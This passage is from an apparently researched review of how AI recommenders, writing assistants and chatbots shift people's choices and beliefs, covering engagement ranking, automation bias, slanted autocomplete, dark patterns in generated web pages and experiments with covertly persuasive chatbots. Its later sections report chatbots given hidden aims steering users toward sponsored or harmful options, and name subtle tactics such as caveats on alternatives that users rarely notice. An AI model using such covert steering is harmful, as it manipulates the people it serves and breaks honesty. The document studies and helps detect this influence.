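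All of this happened in a simulation that the researchers designed so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. They note that real settings may not have that property, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative preference change occurs in practice. The incentive is less hypothetical, because YouTube, Meta and others have worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations.

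*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) shows part of the loop through a field experiment on a short-video platform that wanted its users to sleep more. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform targeted a random group of users with videos of celebrities urging them to rest. Their late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and the increase lasted for weeks afterward. The likely reason is that the system had rarely shown these users celebrity videos and learned from their reactions to show more.

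Luo and colleagues interpret this as the recommender discovering tastes that users already had. If they are right, the experiment shows a recommender learning from users rather than changing them. But they infer those tastes from what people watched, and watching celebrities at 3 a.m. after a reminder to go to bed is weak evidence of what a person wants on reflection. Either way, the experiment doesn't show a recommender making people more predictable.

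### What Twitter users said they wanted

The simpler claim that engagement ranking selects posts people would not choose on reflection has better evidence. Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking with 806 US users in February 2023 (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each user. For comparison, they fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

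| Outcome | Ranked minus chronological timeline (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Comparing the two timelines takes into account that people may follow angry accounts because they like anger. The last row shows that users said they did not want the angriest posts from those accounts, which is evidence against the possibility that they wanted those posts but had no way to ask for them.

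The mismatch is small, though, and limited to political tweets. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the ranked timeline. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and some people may have reported the preferences they wish they had. The audit didn't measure impulsiveness, so it supports the two-selves account but doesn't confirm it.

Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap on X in September and October 2024. They surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that the ranking amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication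 the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Replies may explain the gap. Likes and reposts matched users' values, but Democrats' replies went slightly against theirs, as one would expect if people reply to argue. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), a public summary of the study, makes the broader claim that users engage more with content they disagree with, which the paper's results on likes and reposts don't support. The reply explanation is itself tentative, because the labelled engagement data came from only 149 people and the researchers did not test the cause experimentally.

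### Effects on political attitudes

Even a feed full of unwelcome posts might not change people's opinions. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching X's ranked feed on and off. They randomly assigned 4,965 US users to either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on opinions. Neither change affected party identification, hostility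 between parties or wellbeing.

One explanation for the asymmetry is that people on the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them. If so, the Meta experiments could have missed an effect that had already happened. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The new follows show that a feed can change what users later choose, which is an assumption in the work on preference shifts. They don't show that X's system gained by making users more predictable.

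Changing the ranking has had small effects. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users for six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted compassionate and curious posts and demoted insults. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. An earlier ten-day experiment on X, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), found a shift of about two points.

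Stray and colleagues found that changing the ranking with an extension had no effect on wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension didn't work on phones, where most people use social media, so changing the ranking for everyone might have a larger effect.

### The case for engagement

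The platforms' best reply is that engagement is a good enough measure of value for most users. Cunningham and colleagues report strong evidence that people return more often when a feed ranks posts by predicted engagement. In the 2020 experiments, a chronological feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. A chronological feed is not obviously healthier either, since it increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook.

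In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a return visit is better evidence of value than a long session. But a return visit shows only that the visit is worth more than nothing. The woman watching videos in bed, for example, kept coming back after the value of a session had fallen from 4 to 1. The companies' rankings also include measures of quality, so return visits can't be attributed to ranking by engagement alone.

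Ranking by engagement may not even maximise engagement. The alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 on X.

### Ranking by what users say they want

A company can change the ranking weights without asking users anything. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. A company can also ask a sample of users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and add those predictions to the ranking. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this. One reported that its predictions were typically only weakly correlated with the actual answers, at about 0.2.

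Milli and colleagues simulated a timeline of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Reflective preferences can evidently include confirmation bias. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without this loss of tweets from the other side.

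Having only about 20 tweets to choose from may also have caused the narrowing. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults built their own news feeds, which contained about as much content from across the political spectrum as a feed that maximised engagement. Their feeds resembled the engagement-maximising one less than randomly ordered feeds did.

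People may need help to say what they want from a feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who described their wishes in an interview preferred the resulting feed to a baseline by 48% to 29%. Those who set their preferences by hand were almost evenly split between their feed and the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues note that few users use manual controls in practice.

Tests on live platforms suggest that companies can listen to users without losing much engagement. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that adding questionnaire answers to a short-video recommender's training increased watch time in a seven-day A/B test. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system that lets Instagram users declare interests in their own words. One improvement to it made topics that users had rejected 24% less likely to reappear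 after 28 days, a direct measure of whether the system follows users' stated wishes. Another raised the share of declared interests for which users watched a matching video by about 8%, though any view of at least three seconds counted. Neither a three-second view nor longer watch time shows whether a user was satisfied or couldn't stop watching.

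## How ordinary answers, suggestions and page designs trigger biases

A system can exploit a bias even if nobody has trained or tuned it on people's reactions. For example, an alphabetical list of sofas puts one price first, and that price can act as an anchor. Other ordinary outputs also trigger biases. A tidy paragraph sounds well informed, a suggested sentence is easier to keep than to replace, and a diagnostic label looks like an expert's opinion.

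This route is hard to separate from training on approval in chatbots, because human ratings probably account for some of the chatbots' fluency and confidence. But confident wording can mislead a reader whether or not it came from those ratings.

### Fluent wording taken for accuracy

People often pause or say "um" when they are unsure, and listeners notice the doubt. The psychologist Celeste Kidd, interviewed in Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, points out that algorithms give right and wrong answers with the same apparent confidence.

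*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read a model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged the model's accuracy better when the wording of its explanations reflected its own uncertainty.

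Fluency also affects how readers see a person who writes with AI. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version based on the writer's rating of the issue, their bullet points or their full paragraph, and the writer could edit it. A separate group of 10,017 readers judged the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI.

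With AI, the same writers seemed 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale and 4.5 points more extreme in their politics, and their paragraphs seemed 23.4 points more informative. Writers who had sounded unsure in their own words changed the most, with a gain of 18.3 points at the 10th percentile of apparent confidence, compared with 2.6 at the 90th.

Readers are right that a paragraph with more reasons is more informative, but they are mistaken when they infer the writer's character and views from wording that a model chose. Across the 20 measures, the distortion averaged 10.5 points on a 100-point scale when the model knew only how strongly the writer agreed, and 4.8 points when it only rewrote the writer's own paragraph.

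Writers edited the AI's version just 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, so laziness alone doesn't explain why they edited so rarely. In about half of those cases, they said it expressed their opinion better. Yet most disliked the idea of AI making their politics seem more extreme. Warning them that it might do so had no reliable effect on how often they edited or which version they chose. In a further test with 8,798 readers, Röttger and colleagues found that more distorted writing was more persuasive and earned its writers more trust.

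### First numbers and ranked lists

Suppose a woman wants to sell her car and would value it at $8,000 after reading some adverts. She asks a chatbot for a rough figure and it replies $10,000. If her final estimate gives her own judgement a weight of *w* and the chatbot's figure the rest, it equals

*w* × 8,000 + (1 − *w*) × 10,000.

Moving towards $10,000 can be reasonable, because the chatbot's estimate may reflect information she doesn't have. If both estimates are right on average and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination weights each estimate by one over the square of its typical error. With typical errors of about $1,000 for her estimate and $2,000 for the chatbot's, the chatbot's gets a weight of 0.2, and the combined figure is $8,400. If the first number she sees moves her 40% of the way to $10,000 instead, she asks for $8,800, and $400 of that is due to the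 bias.

Users can rarely work out how much weight to give an AI's answer, but an experiment can hold the answer fixed and change when people see it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with them, as one would expect if an answer seen first acts as an anchor. But they were less likely to agree whether the findings were right or wrong, so the obvious remedy of having people answer first can lead them to resist good advice as well as bad. The sample is small, and people may also stick to a provisional answer because they have committed themselves to it.

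People also give the top results in a ranked list the most attention and trust. In experiments, Epstein and Robertson (2015) rigged search rankings to favour one candidate, which shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. In an ordinary search, the top result usually is more relevant, so trusting the order is a good habit that fails only when a relevant result is inaccurate.

### Automation bias in decision support

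When a decision-support system offers a diagnosis, score or label, automation bias leads the professional making the decision to accept it too readily. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 US clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3. One such model tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Explanations of the biased predictions hardly helped, as accuracy still fell by 9.1 points.

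The clinicians were making hard diagnoses, so deferring to a model may have been reasonable. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, used a task that people can do almost perfectly alone. Participants used pictures of invented tissue samples to judge whether a patient had an invented disease. The answer depended only on whether dark or light cells were more common. Participants classified 60 samples with a simulated AI's recommendation on screen and then 25 without it. The AI was right on 50 of the 60 and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same ratio of dark to light cells.

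The experiments tested whether a warning at the start would help. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment average two versions of the task.

| Experiment | Group | Errors in the first phase | Errors in the second phase, with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Told the AI was 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
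| | Told the AI was 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Told neither | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 adults) | Warned that AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| | Not warned | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 adults) | Warned | 32% | 15% |
| | Not warned | 35% | 24% |
| | Warned, but never given AI advice | 4% | 6% |

As the last row shows, people who never saw the advice made errors on 4% of these samples, compared with about a third for people who did. The AI helped with some other samples, but the average error rate across all 60 was still higher with AI (6% to 7%) than without it (about 3%).

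The evidence that warnings mitigate the problem is weaker than the paper's title implies. Warnings clearly reduced errors in the second experiment. In the first, the only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the uninformed one, in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. In the third, the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute conclude that it still protected people afterwards, because only the unwarned group then did significantly worse than those who had never had AI. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so the gap between 15% and 24% could be chance.

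Noticing the AI's errors also did not stop participants from following its advice on samples they could have checked by eye. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who had AI advice said they had detected mistakes, and on average they estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%.

None of the participants were clinicians. Joseph Kvedar, a Harvard professor of dermatology, raised the same objection to an earlier study by the same two researchers, telling Scientific American that it had very limited implications for doctors and their real tools. The objection applies to the error rates in the table, and the clinicians in Jabbour's study lost less accuracy than these participants. But the clinicians also did worse with biased advice than with no advice.

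### How a small bias grows

In the tissue experiments, the researchers built the error into the AI, but a system can also pick up a slight bias from people, amplify it and pass it back to them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) showed this in a series of experiments with 1,401 people.

Fifty participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these judgements, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

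The increase came from how such a system handles inconsistent labels. When a picture doesn't indicate which answer people will give, the system will be right most often if it gives the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the same classifier on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", and it then gave that answer every time. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same 3-point tilt, its bias stayed at 3 points.

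New participants then judged the faces, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer in about a third of the trials where the classifier's answer differed from theirs. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" also rose, from 50% before they had seen any of the classifier's answers to 61% in the last block of trials.

Other groups went through the same procedure with answers from people instead, or with a false label on the source. The table shows the average shift in their first answers towards "more sad", compared with their own baseline.

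| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Increase in "more sad" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 |
| AI | Another person | 3.9 |
| People | AI | 2.5 |
| People | Another person | 0.9 (not significant) |

Participants learned the bias from the AI and not from other people partly because the AI was more biased. The people whose answers they saw had said "more sad" only 55% of the time. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people learn more from a machine than from an equally biased person. The false labels test that question more directly. Those results suggest that people learn more of a bias when they are told the source is an AI, although the label's effect was clear only as a difference that grew over time.

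In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. They worked with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one and one whose estimates were about 25 points too high. The biased algorithm pushed their estimates up by about 2 points (an effect of 0.28 standard deviations), while the accurate one cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. In a follow-up with only the biased algorithm, the bias in people's estimates rose to 5 points. People gave these estimates before seeing the algorithm's answer, so they had not just copied it.

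The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. A hundred participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing some of these images for a second and a half at a time. They picked the white man 32% of the time before and 38% after. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the figure fell from 28% to 27%. The researchers didn't test how long the change lasted, and some participants may have guessed what they were looking for.

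### Writing suggestions and the writer's opinion

Email programs and word processors now offer to finish people's sentences. People can accept a suggestion with one key press instead of thinking of their own words, so the suggestion works as a default.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The researchers gave the rest an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and instructed it to argue for one side. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their posts. In a survey afterwards, their opinions had moved towards the assistant's side by 0.22 standard deviations if it favoured social media and 0.19 if it was critical. Of those with the favourable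 assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable. The effect on the posts was largest among people who finished quickly, so haste explains part of it, but the effect was still 0.34 standard deviations among those who took four to six minutes.

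Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues extended this work to issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, their two experiments in 2026 had more than 2,500 participants. Participants who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote without AI. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

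The suggestions contained arguments, so some of the shift could be ordinary persuasion. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that a static list had a weaker effect than suggestions that appeared as people wrote, which suggests that persuasion wasn't the only cause. About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, but their opinions also shifted, so typing someone else's view can't explain their shift.

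Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, offer an explanation of how suggestions influence writers. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared whenever a writer paused, which is when people normally think about what to say next. Writers then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out what they thought. Some who disagreed wrote a rebuttal, so the suggestion still determined their topic.

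The logs fit this account. People accepted about 31% of their text from the assistant but saved only about 7.5% of their time, which suggests that they spent much of the difference reading and judging suggestions. Their posts also followed the topics the assistant suggested. Writers still felt in control because they could reject any sentence, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

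Warnings didn't reduce the shift. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, who worked on both the 2023 and 2026 experiments, said the team had warned people before and after writing and that "nothing helped". Warnings did somewhat better in the tissue experiments, perhaps because people there could check each answer against the picture, which isn't possible with an opinion on the death penalty.

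The researchers gave all these assistants a slant. In the 2023 study, 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions supported the chosen side, and an ordinary product is unlikely to be so consistent. Ordinary products do have slants, though. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives the example of Google's autocomplete, which continued the Spanish for "men need" with "to have sexual relations". It is less clear how much a slant of ordinary strength changes opinions.

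### Deceptive designs in generated web pages

Language models also write the code for web pages. A deceptive design, or dark pattern, is a page feature that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make. A preselected insurance policy uses the default effect, and a crossed-out higher price can serve as an anchor. Such features are common online, so a model that learns from existing pages can reproduce them even when the user asks only for a working online shop.

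In *"Create a Fear of Missing Out"* (Krauss, McGill and colleagues, 2025), twenty participants used ChatGPT to build part of an invented online shop and then asked it, in neutral terms, to serve a business goal such as making a sale more likely. All 20 pages contained at least one deceptive design, and the average was five. Only four participants expressed concern about the results, so the people best placed to remove the deceptive designs mostly left them in.

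Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs*, asked Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama models for ordinary shop components, such as a search box or a review section. More than a third of the 312 components they collected contained at least one dark pattern. Dark patterns were more common in components that affect the company's interests.

Both studies measured propensity but not efficacy, because no shoppers used the pages. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the rates may have changed.

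### What to compare an AI's output with

One objection to all these cases is that it is unfair to blame an AI system for effects that any source of advice would have. Defenders of nudging point out that some framing is unavoidable. Human advice has the same problem, since an adviser can sound too sure and a friend who suggests a sentence may change what someone writes.

The objection is right that showing an effect isn't enough, and that its size depends on what the AI is compared with. Most of the experiments compare AI assistance with no assistance. That baseline is reasonable for the tissue task, which people did well alone, and for the clinicians, whose results also include a comparison with an accurate model. It is less useful for writing, and Jakesch and colleagues did not test a balanced assistant or a human co-writer. But their two assistants pushed people in opposite directions,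 so the mere presence of an assistant can't explain the shift.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* compared recommendations that reinforced or challenged gender stereotypes with neutral ones from the same system. Participants saw the recommendations before choosing character traits for men and women. Reinforcing recommendations strengthened participants' stereotypes, and challenging ones reversed them. The effect was large, with a partial eta squared of 0.60, which means that the difference between conditions accounted for 60% of the variation left after other factors.

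In the dots experiment, people's own estimates improved after they had worked with the accurate algorithm, which suggests that AI advice can reduce human bias as well as worsen it. This supports Von Felten's (2025) argument in *Beyond Isolation* that human and AI biases can either amplify or reduce each other. Von Felten argues that researchers should therefore study them together.

Of these studies, only Glickman and Sharot's compares AI advice with human advice on the same task, and the human advice produced no significant increase in bias. But judging faces for half a second is very different from editing an essay or designing a checkout page. Röttger and colleagues compared AI-assisted paragraphs with the writers' own, not with versions revised by a human editor, who might also have made them sound more confident. The studies of generated web pages had no human designers build the same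 components, so they can't show whether a shop would get fewer deceptive designs by hiring a person.

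## Why users do not notice the influence

Most people who wrote with an AI assistant that favored one side of an issue thought its suggestions were balanced, even as their opinions moved towards that side. This kind of mistake is normal because people can't observe what causes their choices, and an AI system's output often contains few clues.

### The limits of introspection

People can nearly always give reasons for a choice, but those reasons may not be what caused it. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which they asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that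 it had mattered.

The sofa customer might likewise say she bought the $900 sofa because it was comfortable, and that could be true. But a $750 sofa would have pleased her just as much, so comfort doesn't explain why she spent the extra $150.

People also tend to think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. One explanation is that they judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by examining their own thoughts, where they find only the reasons for their choices. The customer might agree that the order of prices affects shoppers and still not believe that it affected her.

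A user with perfect insight into her own mind would still never see the answer she would otherwise have received. Comparing groups of users who got different answers can show the average effect, but not the effect on any one user.

### An experiment with sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, made this comparison for shopping. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The software marked a random fifth of the books it showed as sponsored, so about 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. There were five conditions:

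- **Search:** an ordinary search page listed sponsored books first.
- **Neutral chatbot:** a chatbot showed sponsored books first but used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Open persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to push sponsored books strongly, without revealing that they were sponsored.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels.
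- **Hidden persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to push sponsored books subtly, so that nobody would become suspicious.

The chatbots ran on five frontier models, assigned at random: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B. The models didn't differ significantly in how many people they persuaded.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Accuracy among those who reported bias | Detection accuracy overall |
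|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Open persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

With the neutral chatbot, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book, and with open persuasion, 61.2% did. If the persuasion deterred nobody from choosing a sponsored book, then out of every 61 people who chose one, about 34 did so because of the persuasion and 27 would have done so anyway. A person could not tell from her experience which group she was in.

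The way the chatbots persuaded people may also have made their influence hard to notice. They praised sponsored books almost every time, but the amount of praise didn't predict what people chose. The best predictors were caveats about the other books and flat, minimal descriptions of them. The researchers didn't control when the models used these techniques, so the correlation may not be causal. Outright false claims were rare. A shopper who is wary of sales talk will probably look for exaggerated praise and could easily miss how little the chatbot has said about the alternatives.

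### How the researchers scored detection

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked the books the system had seemed to favour from a list of everything it had recommended to them. Their score was the percentage of their picks that were sponsored, so someone who picked two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

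Under open persuasion, few people became suspicious of the chatbot, but those who did usually knew which books it was pushing. Only 22.3% of people reported bias, and they scored 80.1% on average, which gives the overall figure of 17.9%. Of the 82.1 points missing from a perfect score, 77.7 came from people who noticed nothing and 4.4 from wrong picks.

Some of the reports of bias were probably guesses. About 11% of people reported bias even with the search page or the neutral chatbot, and those who did so with the search page were hardly better than chance at identifying the sponsored books. With hidden persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, which was not significantly higher, although they identified the sponsored books more often.

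The score probably underestimates what people in the labelled condition knew. A participant who had read the labels might have reported noticing no bias because the shop had disclosed the promotion. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people saw the labels but didn't consider them when judging whether the chatbot was biased. This problem doesn't affect the data on which books people chose.

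### The book or one dollar

Participants then chose between keeping their book and receiving an extra dollar. Afterwards, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again.

| Condition | Kept the book before the explanation | Kept it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Open persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% |
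| Labelled persuasion | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Hidden persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The differences before the explanation were not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, because otherwise people would have readily given up their books. But the result shows only that persuaded people were about as likely as others to prefer their book to a dollar. They might have liked a different book more. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet most people in every condition took the dollar, so few of them can have felt strongly about their choice.

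Under open persuasion, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book gave it up after learning about the sponsorship, and five people switched the other way. The effect on people with sponsored books may be larger, because these figures include people whose book wasn't sponsored and who had little reason to reconsider.

The drop was just as large in the labelled condition, where people already knew about the sponsorship. The explanation presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, so they learned more from it than from the labels. It may also have annoyed them, so some may have switched without deciding that the book was a bad choice.

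### Hidden aims in advice

Buying a cheap e-book is a minor decision, and people might be more careful with serious ones. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed the problems with a neutral agent, an agent with a hidden aim, or an agent with both a hidden aim and a set of psychological tactics.

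In emotional decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the hidden-aim agent and 12.8% with the neutral one. In financial decisions, the corresponding rates were 62.3% and 35.8% in the paper's abstract, but 61.4% and 28.3% in its results. Adding the tactics made little difference to these rates.

Most people still found the manipulative agents helpful. In the financial decisions, 86.8% found the hidden-aim agent helpful and 78.9% the agent with tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral agent. Without being asked, 13.2% of people with the hidden-aim agent and 28.9% of those with the agent with tactics said it seemed to have ulterior motives. In the emotional decisions, only 8.1% and 9.7% did. More people may have been suspicious without saying so. The tactics may have made the agent's motives easier to detect without making it more effective, but with only about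 39 people in each group, the difference in suspicion could be due to chance.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked 1,035 people in the US and UK about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a chatbot based on GPT-4o. When the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, beliefs moved about 10 points towards it on average. When the hidden aim was beneficial, there was no reliable shift towards it, perhaps because many people already agreed. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user made no significant difference. These results come from the paper's first version, and a later version leaves these tests out.

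These results suggest another reason people miss the influence. Beliefs varied even after a conversation with a neutral chatbot, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. A person whose view moves by 10 points has no obvious reason to suspect the chatbot, since conversations often change people's minds by at least that much.

### Pointing out the tactics

Software might notice steering that people miss. An experiment from October 2026, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested this with 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot, based on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief. About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. After the third reply, the others saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, along with tags on its manipulative replies. They could click on a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted,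 the tactic it used, and its possible hidden aim.

Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the warnings and 3.3 points with them. People who saw the warnings also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 compared with 5.0 on a seven-point scale). But confidence rose by about 11 points in both groups. On average, people without warnings ended up closer to the harmful belief and surer of their opinion than before.

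Warned users challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of their messages, and 40.5% of their messages showed no resistance. These figures include messages sent before the first warning, so they understate how much people resisted after it. People can also discount advice without arguing about it.

The general warnings in the earlier experiments worked much less well, with mixed effects on judgements of tissue samples and none on writers' opinions. Pointing to a particular phrase may explain the difference, but the researchers tested all the features together, and only on a manipulative chatbot. The warnings might have made people distrust good advice too, and some participants may have reported smaller shifts because they knew they were supposed to resist.

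The main obstacle to using such an interface is identifying what the chatbot is doing. In this experiment, the model chose its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface read that plan. The researchers had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model's labels matched theirs barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11).

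Shen and colleagues applied nine existing automated measures of manipulation and persuasion to their conversations. Only one was significantly correlated with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was 0.14. A user reading a single conversation is unlikely to be better at detecting the influence.

### Steering by instruction and by accident

In all four studies, researchers instructed models to steer people. The results show what users can detect, but they don't show how often AI systems steer people by accident.

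Shen and colleagues' comparison groups, which used two neutral chatbots, provide some evidence about unplanned effects. Beliefs moved by −0.5 points when the chatbot had personal information about the user and by 3.5 points when it didn't, and the second shift was significant on only one of two tests. So a chatbot without a hidden aim had little or no consistent effect on these beliefs.

The neutral chatbot in the book experiment is closer to the sofa case, because it had no instructions to persuade anyone and the software simply put one book first. Of the participants who used it, 26.8% chose a sponsored book, which was significantly more than the 20% expected by chance but not significantly more than with the search page. The influence was small, and participants were almost completely unaware of it, with a detection accuracy of only 3.6%.

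Accidental steering may often be harder to notice than instructed steering because it is likely to be weaker, and people in the book experiment noticed weaker persuasion less. But nobody is trying to conceal accidental steering, and users do notice some of it, such as blatant flattery.

### Complaints, satisfaction surveys and labels

Complaints can expose faults that users see, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system isn't influencing them. Compared with the neutral chatbot, hidden persuasion led about 14 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book, but only about 4 more reported bias, and that smaller difference could be due to chance. Those people were answering a direct question, whereas a customer would have to think of the problem herself and decide that complaining was worth her time.

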